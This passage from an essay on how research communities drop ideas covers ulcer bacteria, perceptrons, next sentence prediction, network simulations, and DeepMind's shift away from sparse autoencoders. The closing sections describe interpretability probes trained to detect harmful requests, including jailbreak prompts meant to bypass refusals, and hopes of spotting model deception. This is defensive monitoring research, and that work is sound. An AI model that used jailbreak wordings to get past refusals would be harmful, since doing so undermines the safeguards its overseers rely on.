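Mentions of bacteria stayed at about 0.4% of entries after 1954, when they should have become rarer if Palmer had ended an active line of research. This is weaker evidence than the search of full texts, because most of the ten earlier entries that mentioned bacteria were about something else, such as infections after an ulcer had burst.

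Researchers who gave up on the bacterial theory of ulcers before 1954 had several reasons. Some had tested the wrong bacteria. One group blamed *Bacillus coli* and another streptococci, and later researchers could not reproduce either result. Edward Rosenow, who had proposed streptococci, also believed that the infection began in places such as the teeth and tonsils, so he advised surgeons to remove the infected areas, which was dangerous and impractical. These failures were evidence against particular bacteria and a particular mechanism, but they made the whole theory look worse. Meanwhile, treatments that reduced acid seemed to work, and the many ulcers among soldiers in the Second World War drew attention to stress.

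Radomski and colleagues cannot say when the decline began, because their search starts in 1943. The bacterial theory may have faded slowly or collapsed suddenly, or it may never have been popular, in which case "abandoned" is the wrong word. They also searched only English-language papers, and software had assigned subject labels to 80 of their 186 search results that nobody had checked. Still, a count of four out of 162 makes it unlikely that there was a thriving programme for Palmer to stop.

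Their conclusion that Palmer didn't cause the decline is compatible with Šešelja and Straßer's earlier conclusion. Doctors may have neglected a theory that deserved pursuit, for reasons that had little to do with Palmer's study, which people later blamed.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

The perceptron was an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, developed in the late 1950s. In his Mark 1 machine, 400 inputs fed an image into 512 intermediate units, which fed eight outputs. Training could change only the connections to the outputs, so researchers call the machine a single-layer perceptron.

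Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT analysed the limits of such machines in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). The simplest limit concerns the "exclusive or" function: an output unit should switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Let the two connections have weights *a* and *b*, and let the unit switch on when the total it receives exceeds a threshold *t*. It must then satisfy four conditions:

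- With neither input on, it stays off: 0 ≤ *t*
- With only the first on, it switches on: *a* > *t*
- With only the second on, it switches on: *b* > *t*
- With both on, it stays off: *a* + *b* ≤ *t*

Adding the second and third conditions gives *a* + *b* > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *a* + *b* > *t*, which contradicts the last condition. No choice of weights can work, however long the machine trains.

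A similar argument applies to judging whether a shape is connected, if each intermediate unit takes input from only a small area. Suppose a disconnected shape would become connected if either its left end or its right end were changed, but would stay disconnected if both were. If each change alone raises the total above the threshold, the two together raise it further, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the shape as connected. Minsky and Papert also proved that a perceptron needs at least one intermediate unit that takes input from every point to tell whether an image has an odd number of lit points.

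These proofs are correct but concern machines with a single layer of adjustable connections. A network can solve "exclusive or" with one added intermediate unit that switches on only when both inputs are on and then strongly inhibits the output. Minsky and Papert offered only their "intuitive judgement that the extension" to several trainable layers "is sterile". They said that confirming or rejecting this judgement was an important research problem.

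Many people remembered *Perceptrons* as proof that neural networks in general had failed. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, wrote that the book had demonstrated "something much less than this", and that more than half of it was about what perceptrons could do. He was defending his own work, but he also admitted that some hostility lay behind the book and that it had misleadingly treated single-layer machines as central to the field.

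### The groups that had already left

Olazaran interviewed many of the researchers involved and found that they had known about these limits for years. A 1961 review used "exclusive or" to illustrate the weakness of single-layer networks. In 1962, Rosenblatt published a list of 15 unsolved problems, including telling a figure from its background and training networks with more layers. By about 1966, three years before *Perceptrons* appeared, Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had turned to signal processing and one at the Stanford Research Institute to robotics. Rosenblatt kept working on neural networks until his death in 1971, but he could not get money for the larger machines he wanted to build.

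The parallel with Palmer isn't exact, because Minsky had been making many of the same arguments in public since the late 1950s. Olazaran thinks these arguments had already contributed to the decline by the mid-1960s, and that *Perceptrons* was only the final cause.

Olazaran's later article, *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), attributes the official version of events to the rise of symbolic AI, a rival approach in which programs manipulate symbols according to rules. As symbolic AI gained funding and authority, people came to treat a debatable judgement about neural networks as a settled result. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block had replied to the book in 1970, pointing out that people can't see at a glance whether a large number of dots is odd or even, so failing that test didn't discredit a model of human perception. He also described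 the single-layer machine as a temporary step towards more complex ones.

Still, the researchers who left had a serious technical reason. Widrow told Olazaran that his group had "tried, and tried, and tried" to train networks with several adjustable layers, and that he probably stopped because they failed. Research on neural networks revived in the 1980s with backpropagation, a method that passes the error signal back through every layer. Even then, one small network needed 2,232 rounds of training to learn the logical function "exclusive or". Papert thought this could count as either a success or an embarrassment.

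### A test for premature abandonment

A community abandons an idea prematurely if it stops pursuing the idea while the available evidence still justifies the work. Later success doesn't prove that the idea was abandoned prematurely, because people at the time may have had good reasons to stop. The idea was probably still worth pursuing if the tests used to reject it could not have detected the effect, people already had answers to the known objections, and somebody had the resources to continue.

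The remedy also depends on whether the negative result caused the decline or came after it, though the timing doesn't show whether the idea deserved more work. If a flawed study drives researchers away, a better study might keep them. If they have already left, a better study may have few readers, and researchers will need some other reason to return.

By this test, doctors probably neglected the bacterial theory prematurely. The perceptron case is harder to judge. Nobody had shown that networks with several trainable layers would fail, but researchers in the 1960s had no good answer to the objection that they couldn't train them. Widrow was right to put his effort into something that worked, but so much depended on finding a training method that it would probably have been worth paying a few people to keep looking.

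Next sentence prediction resembles Palmer's case only in part. RoBERTa's developers changed the inputs when they removed the loss, so their experiment was about as unsuitable for detecting the loss's contribution as Palmer's stain was for detecting the bacteria. XLNet's developers ran a better test, but on a different kind of model. Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz later found that the loss had a benefit, but too small a one to make up for the harm from the paired inputs. So although a better stain revealed the bacteria, the better experiment did not justify next sentence prediction as BERT used it.

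Within two months of RoBERTa, ALBERT answered the main objections to next sentence prediction with a sentence-order task that wasted less context and that a model couldn't solve by recognising topics. The underlying idea was therefore still worth pursuing in late 2019, and several teams did so. Their later results were mostly small or inconsistent, which made it more reasonable to stop.

RoBERTa's result also came after the decline had begun, since XLM, XLNet and SpanBERT had already dropped the task. Unlike Palmer's study in the revised history, it probably affected what happened next, because later developers cited it and copied its recipe. A count of pretraining papers before and after July 2019, like the one for ulcers, would show how far the decline had gone by then.

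On this evidence, developers were right to drop BERT's version of the task, although the best-known experiment was a poor reason to drop it. There is a stronger case that they gave up too early on the wider family of objectives about how sentences connect. Quick Thoughts, which belongs to that family, did best of 14 auxiliary tasks in 2020, but developers of the prominent recent encoders still train on masked words alone. Even this case is modest, because nobody has shown that Quick Thoughts helps models trained on as much text as RoBERTa.

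### Where the analogy fails

Whether next sentence prediction works depends on the model, the amount of text, the downstream task and the alternatives, so researchers can be right to drop a method and right to take it up again ten years later. By contrast, bacteria caused ulcers in 1954 whether or not anyone could see them. Šešelja and colleagues make a related distinction. They judge whether a theory deserves pursuit partly by what it might explain, but a technology by its usefulness, ease of handling, benefits and dangers.

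An auxiliary objective becomes unnecessary if more training text teaches a model everything the objective would have taught it. Causes can't replace each other in this way. Bacteria remained a cause of ulcers even when doctors had a good treatment for acid. Until the late 1970s, their most reliable ulcer treatment was vagotomy, which cuts the nerve that controls acid secretion. Its success encouraged them to regard acid as the main cause of ulcers, although the operation could work just as well if bacteria had started the damage. RoBERTa's success was equally weak evidence about whether the next-sentence loss was useful.

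Mistakes also did more harm in the ulcer case. Patients went without antibiotics for decades, while a developer who wrongly drops an auxiliary objective usually ends up with a slightly worse or more expensive model. Retesting an objective is also fairly quick. A team with enough hardware could have filled the gap in RoBERTa's table within weeks. Dropping a method on thin evidence is therefore less risky, but only if someone eventually runs the test.

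The historical cases apply better to a training objective when it depends on a hypothesis that researchers can test in other ways. Next sentence prediction, for example, depended on the hypothesis that models understand language better if they learn how passages connect. Its failure is only as much evidence against that hypothesis as the failure to reproduce Rosenow's results with streptococci was against the broader hypothesis that bacteria cause ulcers.

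## Models of how a research community drops an option

Philosophers of science use simulations to study how research communities drop options, because they can run the same imaginary community thousands of times and change one thing, such as who reads whose results. They can't do this with real history, for example by rerunning the 1950s without Palmer's study to see whether the bacterial theory of ulcers would have done better. In these simulations, careful researchers sometimes abandon the better of two methods through bad luck alone. How often this happens depends on the details, some of which are quite different in machine learning.

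### Two unlucky results

Kevin Zollman adapted his model from one by two economists, Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Researchers choose between two methods, like gamblers choosing between two slot machines with unknown payouts. In each round:

1. Each researcher uses whichever method they currently think is better.
2. They see their own results, and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.
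3. They update their beliefs with Bayes' rule, which prescribes how far a piece of evidence should move a belief.

Researchers learn about an uncertain method only if somebody uses it. If they all switch away from it at once, nobody collects the evidence that could bring them back.

Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, gives an example with four medical researchers. They know how well the old treatment works, but a new one might be better or worse. In this case Bayes' rule is

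new odds = old odds × P(result if the new treatment is better) ÷ P(result if it is worse)

Suppose the new treatment really is better. C and D try it, and both get a mildly discouraging result, which has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. Each result multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by two thirds. D starts with odds of 0.66/0.34, or 1.94, and the two results lower them to 0.86, a probability of 46%.

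| Researcher | Initial belief that the new treatment is better | Treatment used | Belief after seeing both results | Belief after seeing only their own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | Old | 18% | 33% |
| B | 49% | Old | 30% | 49% |
| C | 51% | New | 32% | 41% |
| D | 66% | New | 46% | 56% |

All four now prefer the old treatment. They learn nothing about the new one by using the old one, so they never change their minds, even though none of them has reasoned badly. The probability of two discouraging results in the first round is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If D had not seen C's result, D would have tried the new treatment again.

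The risk continues after the first round. Suppose each result is mildly encouraging or mildly discouraging, and both kinds are equally strong evidence. The group gives up if discouraging results ever outnumber encouraging ones by two, which has a (0.4/0.6)², or about 44%, chance of happening. If C and D worked in isolation, C would give up when discouraging results led by one and D when they led by two, so the chance that both eventually give up is (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6)², or about 30%. But A and B would then never hear about the new treatment's successes, so the best arrangement is presumably somewhere between isolation and full sharing.

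### Who sees whose results

Zollman simulated research communities that differed in who saw whose results. In a "cycle", each researcher sees the results of two neighbours, while in a "complete" network everyone sees all the results. Researchers chose between two methods, one that succeeded 50% of the time and one that succeeded 50.1% of the time, and each tried their preferred method 1,000 times per round. With ten researchers, the cycle settled on the better method in about 97% of runs and the complete network in about 89%.

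Zollman also tested every possible network of three to six researchers, running each 10,000 times. The best single predictor of success was density, the share of possible connections that exist, and denser networks did worse. When only one of six researchers still used the better method, a complete network was almost three times as likely as the most reliable network to have nobody using it a round later. But dense networks were much faster, because good results spread as quickly as bad ones.

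In the 2010 version of the model, the researchers don't know either success rate. For each method, a researcher keeps a count of successes, α, and of failures, β, and estimates the success rate as

α ÷ (α + β)

The counts start at random values between 0 and 4, which represent initial opinions. These opinions can mislead a researcher even without unlucky results. Suppose a researcher starts with α = 1 and β = 3 for a method that works 80% of the time, and α = 3 and β = 1 for one that works 75% of the time. The researcher then estimates their success rates at 25% and 75%, uses the second method, finds that it works about as well as expected, and never tries the first.

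Larger starting counts make researchers more stubborn. Someone who begins with 4 successes and 4 failures, then sees 8 successes in 12 trials, raises the estimate from 50% to 60%. Someone who begins with 50 of each raises it only to about 52%. Zollman gave groups of seven researchers random starting counts and raised the upper limit on those counts. With a limit of 1,000, the cycle still did best. At around 3,000 the network hardly mattered, and at the highest limits the complete network was clearly best. Stubborn researchers kept testing both methods for long enough, but they then needed to see everyone's data before they changed their minds. Stubborn, poorly connected groups often failed to agree within 10,000 rounds.

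Zollman concluded that a community needs "transient diversity", meaning that its members should pursue different approaches for a while and then converge. He illustrated this with the ulcer case, but that case is a poor example if researchers had already lost interest in bacteria before Palmer's study.

Biased researchers can also produce temporary diversity. Gabriel and O'Connor (2026), in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, simulated researchers who tend to ignore colleagues' results they find surprising. If a researcher thinks a result had probability λ, they accept it with probability λ^*t*, where *t* is the strength of the bias. Groups with a higher *t*, up to 0.75, settled on the better method more often but took longer. In a version where researchers always rejected unlikely results, some groups split permanently into two camps.

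Part of this benefit may come from researchers using less data, much as if they had fewer colleagues, rather than from bias. With 1,000 trials, even the most likely result has a probability of only about 2.5%, so a researcher with *t* = 0.25 accepts it only about 40% of the time.

### When sharing results does little harm

Zollman's two methods were extremely hard to tell apart. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with larger differences between the methods, more researchers and different amounts of data. The table covers groups of ten with 1,000 trials per round. Its middle column shows the difference between the methods divided by the standard deviation (about 1.6 percentage points) of one researcher's result.

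| Success rates | Difference ÷ noise | Cycle's advantage over the complete network |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50.1% | 0.06 | About 8 points |
| 50% and 51% | 0.6 | Under 2 points |
| 50% and 52.5% | 1.6 | None |

The cycle's advantage over the complete network also shrank in large groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the cycle found the better method in every run, and the complete network found it in 99.12% of runs. But the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average, while the complete network took 20.

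Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that limiting communication helps only when researchers have little data and the methods are nearly equal. They point out that it would be odd to hide data when good data are scarce. They suggest that researchers could instead keep testing both methods, or agree on how much evidence they need before dropping one. They also think the result is less worrying than it first seemed, because nobody knows which model settings best match a real scientific community.

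In a later review, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) agrees that diversity matters mainly for hard problems. He also cites several laboratory experiments in which groups of people searching for good solutions sometimes did better when they could see less of each other's work.

By the measure in the table, many ablations are easy problems. In the earlier example of an objective that adds 0.3 points, the noise in a comparison of two single runs was also about 0.30, so the ratio is 1.0, between the second and third rows. If ten groups kept testing such an objective, they would rarely settle on the wrong answer, however widely they shared their results. But machine learning researchers often stop after one or two comparisons, and hiding results wouldn't fix that.

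### Keeping several approaches alive for a time

A simple way to avoid losing a good method is to usually use the method that looks best but occasionally try another. Rosenstock and colleagues modeled researchers who each explored in this way with a fixed probability. The cycle did better than the complete network when researchers explored 5% of the time, but worse when they explored 35% of the time. If researchers explore enough on their own, the community can share all its results and still keep testing alternatives.

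A researcher who spends a year on an unpromising objective will probably have little to publish, while everyone else benefits from learning that it failed. Zollman notes that individuals may therefore explore less than would be best for the community.

Funding bodies are in a better position to pay for exploration. They can give most of their money to the most promising approaches and reserve a smaller share for others. Funders in the same field can also coordinate so that they don't all back the same idea. Reviewers tend to prefer safe and familiar proposals, so some reformers favour partial lotteries, in which the funder rejects clearly weak applications, may accept the outstanding ones, and draws lots among the rest. Labs that need expensive equipment can't switch topics easily, and long grants would let a few of them stay with an unpopular approach. Researchers who work on unpopular approaches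 may also deserve extra credit or pay, since they are less likely to make a discovery.

Research teams can benefit from working separately for a short time, though they don't need to keep their work secret. Four teams on the Event Horizon Telescope project made their images of a black hole independently before comparing them, so that one team's mistake couldn't spread to the others. Several machine learning teams could similarly write their own versions of an objective before seeing each other's scores. If only one version failed, they would suspect that team's implementation before the objective itself.

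Long-term secrecy is harder to defend. Simulations suggest that a group that reads everyone's results but publishes none of its own does better than the others, partly because the others have less data and keep exploring for longer. The others can end up with the worse method. Companies that train large models are in a similar position when they read the public literature but keep their failed ablations private. Requiring them to publish after a delay could help everyone else.

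A research community that never drops an approach wastes effort, since most of the approaches it would otherwise drop really are worse than the alternatives. It may also stay divided over questions that the evidence has settled.

### The case for dropping ideas quickly

A run spent on a doubtful idea can't go to a new one. Suppose a team can afford 80 runs and has a long list of ideas. One idea in twenty adds 0.5 points and the rest add nothing. The standard deviation between seeds is 0.2, and the team has run the baseline so often that it knows the true score. It uses a one-sided 5% threshold, so a useless idea passes one time in twenty. An idea tested *n* times must then beat the baseline by

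1.645 × 0.2 ÷ √*n*

With one run, this is 0.33 points, and a good idea passes about 80% of the time. The figures below are averages.

| Plan | Good ideas tested | Good ideas found | Useless ideas accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 80 ideas once | 4 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Test 10 ideas eight times | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Test 63 ideas once, then run each one that passes three more times | 3.2 | 2.5 | 0.15 |

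Testing ten ideas eight times each almost never misses a good one, but about 60% of the time the ten include no good ideas. An idea that passes is about as likely to be useless as good, because the 5% threshold lets through the same share of useless ideas however many runs each one gets. Testing 80 ideas once each finds over six times as many good ones, although more than half of the ideas that pass are useless. The third plan also uses about 80 runs and removes nearly all the false positives, but it finds slightly fewer good ideas.

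The quick test also justifies moving on after a failure. One failed run lowers the chance that an idea is good from 5% to about 1.1%, so an untried idea is more than four times as likely to be good as one that has failed once.

This argument depends on the size of the gain. If good ideas add only 0.2 points, one run detects 26% of them. An idea that has failed once still has a 3.9% chance of being good, compared with 5% for an untried idea, so the failure gives little reason to prefer a new one. The argument also assumes that all the ideas looked equally promising beforehand. Suppose researchers had independent reasons, such as a diagnostic test like ALBERT's, to put an idea's chances at 30%. One failed run would lower that to about 8%, so a second attempt would still be more promising than an untried idea at 5%.

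A single run can therefore be a sensible way to screen ideas but a poor basis for rejecting them permanently. The team loses about one good idea in five at the first test, which it can accept because it needs only some of the good ideas. But if it publishes the failures and other researchers read them as proof that the ideas don't work, the whole field loses the same good ideas because one team was short of computing power.

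The calculation also assumes that every missed idea was missed by chance. More runs of the same experiment would not show the value of an objective that failed because of a confound, or because it helps only in larger models.

### Cheap retries and expensive ones

In Zollman's model, nobody returns to a method once everyone has dropped it. Dropped methods are easier to revive in machine learning, because researchers can test an objective on a small model while still using the standard method for their other work. Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz did this with next sentence prediction after the developers of several well-known models had dropped it. Some researchers will probably always be curious enough to run such tests, so the field is unlikely to lose an objective for good if its benefit appears in small models.

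Objectives that help only at scale, as four-token prediction did on coding tasks, are at more risk of being wrongly dropped. A university group that retried four-token prediction at 0.3 billion parameters would have wrongly concluded that it was useless, and running more seeds would only have made the group more confident. Few organisations can afford to test objectives on very large models, and those that can mostly read the same papers. For questions that need such tests, the field looks more like Zollman's small, well-connected groups, where a few misleading results can end all testing.

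The two-method model also leaves out the way parts of a recipe interact. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) describes a simulation in which a research strategy is a list of *N* decisions, and the payoff from each depends on *K* of the others:

value of a strategy = (payoff from decision 1 + … + payoff from decision *N*) ÷ *N*

If *K* is zero, researchers can improve a strategy one decision at a time. As *K* grows, they are more likely to get stuck with a strategy that no single change improves, even though a better one exists. In a small example, ConceptLM's two extra losses improved word prediction only when combined.

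In the simulation, researchers sometimes look at their neighbours' lists of decisions and copy the most successful list in full, if it is better than their own. Developers did much the same when they copied RoBERTa's recipe, including the choice to drop next sentence prediction. *Better than Best* reports simulations in which groups could do better when members copied a random solution that was better than their own, instead of always copying the best one they knew of. Random copying keeps more solutions in use for longer.

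Another difference is that machine learning methods improve as people work on them, whereas each method in Zollman's model has a fixed success rate. A comparison between a standard method and a neglected one measures

observed gap = gap in potential + gap in accumulated refinement

Suppose a neglected objective would score 0.5 points higher than the standard one if both had received equal attention, but years of tuning have added a full point to the standard objective's score. The neglected objective will look 0.5 points worse in every careful comparison. Researchers will then put more work into the standard objective, and the gap will grow.

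Path dependence means that early choices make later ones harder to reverse. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) argues that machine learning is extremely prone to it. Researchers have spent years building software for neural networks and learning how to make them work. Anyone who tries a different approach has to manage without that software and experience, and can expect less interest in the results. Each time researchers exploit the established approach instead of exploring another, exploiting it becomes easier, which tilts the next choice further towards it.

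Two examples support parts of this argument. Convolutional networks, an older design for recognising images, had fallen behind Transformers, but they became competitive again on large image datasets when researchers gave them some of the engineering improvements developed for newer models. Part of the Transformer's lead therefore came from refinements that the older design could also use. In metric learning, which trains models to place similar items close together, a decade of new methods brought very little progress once researchers accounted for the extra computing power. This is a case of false adoption, but the cause is similar, since nobody had an incentive to keep tuning the older baselines.

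Fishman and Hancox-Li conclude that researchers can find out whether an alternative is better than the dominant design only by putting a similar amount of time and energy into it. No field could do that for every idea, and they acknowledge that concentrating on one design has advantages, such as letting researchers in vision and language read each other's papers and share techniques.

Path dependence should be weaker for auxiliary objectives than for alternatives to neural networks, because researchers can retry an objective with the same architecture, hardware and most of the same code. It still has some effect. For example, next sentence prediction became harder to retry after Hugging Face removed its scripts for it.

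## Sparse autoencoders and the decision to move research elsewhere

In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside language models, lowered the priority of its research on sparse autoencoders. The team had spent much of the previous year on the method, but a far simpler one had beaten it in a practical test. The team published its doubts along with its results, so readers can see which evidence the decision rested on.

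### Training a sparse autoencoder

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. A single number usually responds to many unrelated concepts, so people can't learn much by looking at it. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a longer one in which nearly every entry is zero and each of the others should stand for one recognisable concept. An encoder turns the activations *x* into these features *z*, and a decoder tries to rebuild the activations from them. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a common version of the loss:

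loss = (squared distance between *x* and the rebuilt *x*) + λ × (|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The squared distance is the reconstruction term, which penalises lost information. The sum is the sparsity term, which penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Some versions drop the sparsity term and keep only the few largest features.

To find out what a feature means, researchers collect the texts that activate it most and look for what those texts have in common, often with the help of another language model. Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge this way. When its researchers increased the feature's activation, the chatbot brought up the bridge in its answers.

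The loss doesn't measure whether features match concepts, so it can favor the wrong ones. Suppose a model represents "French" and "cooking" as two directions at right angles, and a recipe for bouillabaisse has a strength of 2 on each. With two separate features, the sparsity term would be 4λ. A single "French cooking" feature, pointing halfway between them, would reconstruct the same activations with a strength of about 2.8, which lowers the term to about 2.8λ. If the two concepts appear together often enough, the autoencoder may learn the combination instead of its parts.

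Some alignment researchers hoped eventually to use sparse autoencoders to list everything a model represents and check the list for signs of danger, a plan sometimes called enumerative safety. Others would have settled for a partial view that helped them notice deception or debug strange behaviour. Neither group had a list of a model's true concepts to compare the features with, so developers mostly measured progress by how well an autoencoder rebuilt activations with a given number of features. DeepMind's team later called this one of its "significant tactical errors", because they couldn't learn from better reconstruction what the features were good for.

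### A test on harmful requests

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads the activations directly. People supply labelled examples, and training finds a weight for each activation:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + *b*

A high score means the concept is probably present. Researchers can also train a probe on an autoencoder's features, usually just a few of them.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind expected probes limited to a few meaningful features to work better on unfamiliar text. A probe with thousands of weights can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples, and limiting it to a few such features might force it to use the ones that matter.

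They tested this on Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, by training probes to detect prompts with harmful intent. The 4,046 training examples mixed harmful requests with ordinary ones. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to bypass a model's refusals. The team also turned some harmful requests into innocent prompts, for instance by asking only how many words the request contained. To test the probes on unfamiliar data, they used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with two jailbreaks and two innocent rewrites that were absent from the training data.

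The score was AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single feature could not fit the training examples. Probes on about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Giving the autoencoders extra training on chat data closed about half the gap.

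Part of the problem was that the rebuilt activations had lost information. When the team trained a linear probe on them instead of the originals, its AUROC fell by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. With the larger drop, a probe that had misranked about one in 1,000 pairs of positive and negative examples would misrank about one in 20.

The autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing misleading clues in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts detected question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and similar clues before the final comparison. Doing so presumably improved the linear probe as well, so the scores understate what the autoencoders contributed.

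The team wrote that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE [sparse autoencoder] research for the moment and exploring other directions". It did not think SAEs were useless and said they would remain "a tool in our toolkit", but it speculated that the field was "over-invested in them". It called its own probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". Other groups had also reported poor results on probing, on steering models and on making models forget dangerous knowledge, and convincing successes were rare.

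### Gains that vanished against better baselines

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest of those outside tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Their main model was also Gemma 2 9B, and they repeated the core tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

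They compared autoencoder probes with five standard classifiers trained on raw activations, including logistic regression, the usual linear probe. To imitate someone choosing a tool, they picked the best classifier for each task on validation data and then scored it on separate test data. They did this once with only the standard classifiers and once with autoencoder probes added to the options. In tests with wrong labels or unfamiliar prompts, where validation data would be misleading, they compared an autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression.

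| Condition | What the researchers varied | Effect of using autoencoder probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | Nothing | Slightly worse |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced data | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the labels flipped | No average gain |
| Unfamiliar prompts | Translations and other changes, on eight tasks | Often worse |

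In one of the failures, a feature for mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64 because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The feature was closer to a detector for the English words than for the concept its description suggested.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to reproduce a result from Anthropic, which had reported that autoencoder probes slightly beat ordinary ones at detecting biological misuse when they used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni's team had been using only the last token. When they switched to highest values, the share of tasks on which autoencoder probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes were still using only one token. The share fell to 8.7% when the team added an ordinary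 probe that learned which tokens to attend to.

These percentages represent very few tasks. The paper reports that the experiment covered 60 datasets, but the three figures exactly match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. So the "gain" was probably about eight tasks, and the better baseline reduced it by five.

The researchers had a similar result when they used features to find mistakes in datasets. One feature flagged ungrammatical sentences that were labelled grammatical in CoLA, the grammar test. A panel of three language models later judged a quarter of a sample of CoLA's labels to be wrong. The researchers then found that logistic regression could flag such sentences too. They concluded that anyone improving a new method should put "equivalent effort" into the baselines. They conceded that features made the errors easier to find, because tools for browsing features already existed. They also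 conceded that an autoencoder can show several patterns in a dataset, while a single classifier shows only the strongest.

Their setup gave the baselines one advantage, because they ran the comparison at the layer where the baselines worked best, and autoencoder probes might have worked better at another. The October 2026 survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* also warns against attributing every disagreement between studies to how they combined tokens, since the studies also differed in features, classifiers and baselines.

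Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both this study and DeepMind's, so the studies were not fully independent. Any bias probably favoured the autoencoders, though, because both researchers had spent months or years building them.

### Noise, task choice or a real gap

DeepMind's main result is unlikely to be due to chance. Using rebuilt activations lowered AUROC by 0.048, while an AUROC near 0.95 would have a standard error of about 0.004 if about half of the 3,850 unfamiliar prompts were harmful. Variation between seeds also looks small. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), which tests a much smaller model, describes differences of up to 0.3 percentage points in probe accuracy as comparable to seed noise. That is a different measure on a different model, but seed noise would have to be far larger to explain the drop DeepMind found.

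Noise matters more for the claim that autoencoders weren't getting better, which remains unresolved. Smith and colleagues tried several ways of retraining theirs and found no clear differences, but suspected their setup was too noisy to show any. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer ones did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

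A more serious objection concerns the choice of task. One reader of DeepMind's post pointed out that if you have clean, labelled examples of a concept, a linear probe is close to the ideal tool for finding it. An autoencoder is trained without the labels, and its features can't contain more information than the activations they came from. Smith and colleagues were themselves no longer sure that even a perfect autoencoder should outperform the probe. "Harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, in which case the autoencoder could work properly and still do worse. Or the autoencoder might have missed some of the relevant concepts. The result, like that of a failed ablation, was consistent with both explanations.

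The team answered that people want to detect harmful intent, so a tool that can't isolate it is less useful, whatever the reason. That is a fair judgement about monitoring prompts, but much weaker evidence about tasks that nobody has labels for.

Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, replied to Smith and colleagues that such tasks were where interpretability could help most. In earlier work, he and others took a classifier that relied partly on gender to guess people's professions from short biographies, and switched off the features that seemed to be about gender. They didn't need any examples labelled by gender to do this. Marks admitted that the task was a poor demonstration because deleting the words that indicated gender also worked well, but he still thought the general argument held.

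So the gap was real, but it was on tasks that suited the competing method. DeepMind's wider argument didn't depend on any one of those tasks. The team reasoned that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it should not have been so hard to find cases where they clearly outperformed other methods.

### Steering with better-chosen features

Some of the earlier failures did come from how researchers had used the features. Steering means changing a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, had found autoencoders poor at this, but it had used the feature that best detected the concept in text.

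*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) showed that a feature that detects a concept often can't produce it in the model's output. One feature responded strongly to the word "primary", but turning it up made the model repeat "school". Another had no such link to its input but reliably made the model write about hair. To find features of the second kind, the researchers turned each feature up once on a neutral prompt, measured how much more likely its associated words became, and discarded features with little effect.

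The scores below combine how well the output expresses the concept, how fluent it is and how well it follows the user's instruction. Higher scores are better.

| Method on Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained edit to the activations | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Autoencoder, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder, Arad and colleagues' rerun | 0.293 | 0.387 |
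| The same, keeping only effective features | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a twofold to threefold improvement, which is true relative to AxBench's scores. Relative to their own rerun, the filter improved the score by a factor of 1.9 at one layer and 1.2 at the other. The rest of the gain came from rerunning the test, perhaps because they used different instructions or because the language model judging the answers was inconsistent. The filtered average also appears to leave out every concept whose feature failed the filter, while the other methods were tested on all the concepts.

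Later work supports the narrower point that the choice of features matters. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the features most correlated with a behaviour are often not the best for producing it. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) could partly predict from an autoencoder's weights alone which features would be hard to steer with, though less well in a model's deeper layers. AxBench had therefore tested autoencoders with a poor method of choosing features. But even with a better method, they remain far less effective than prompting the model, at least for concepts that are easy to ask for in a prompt.

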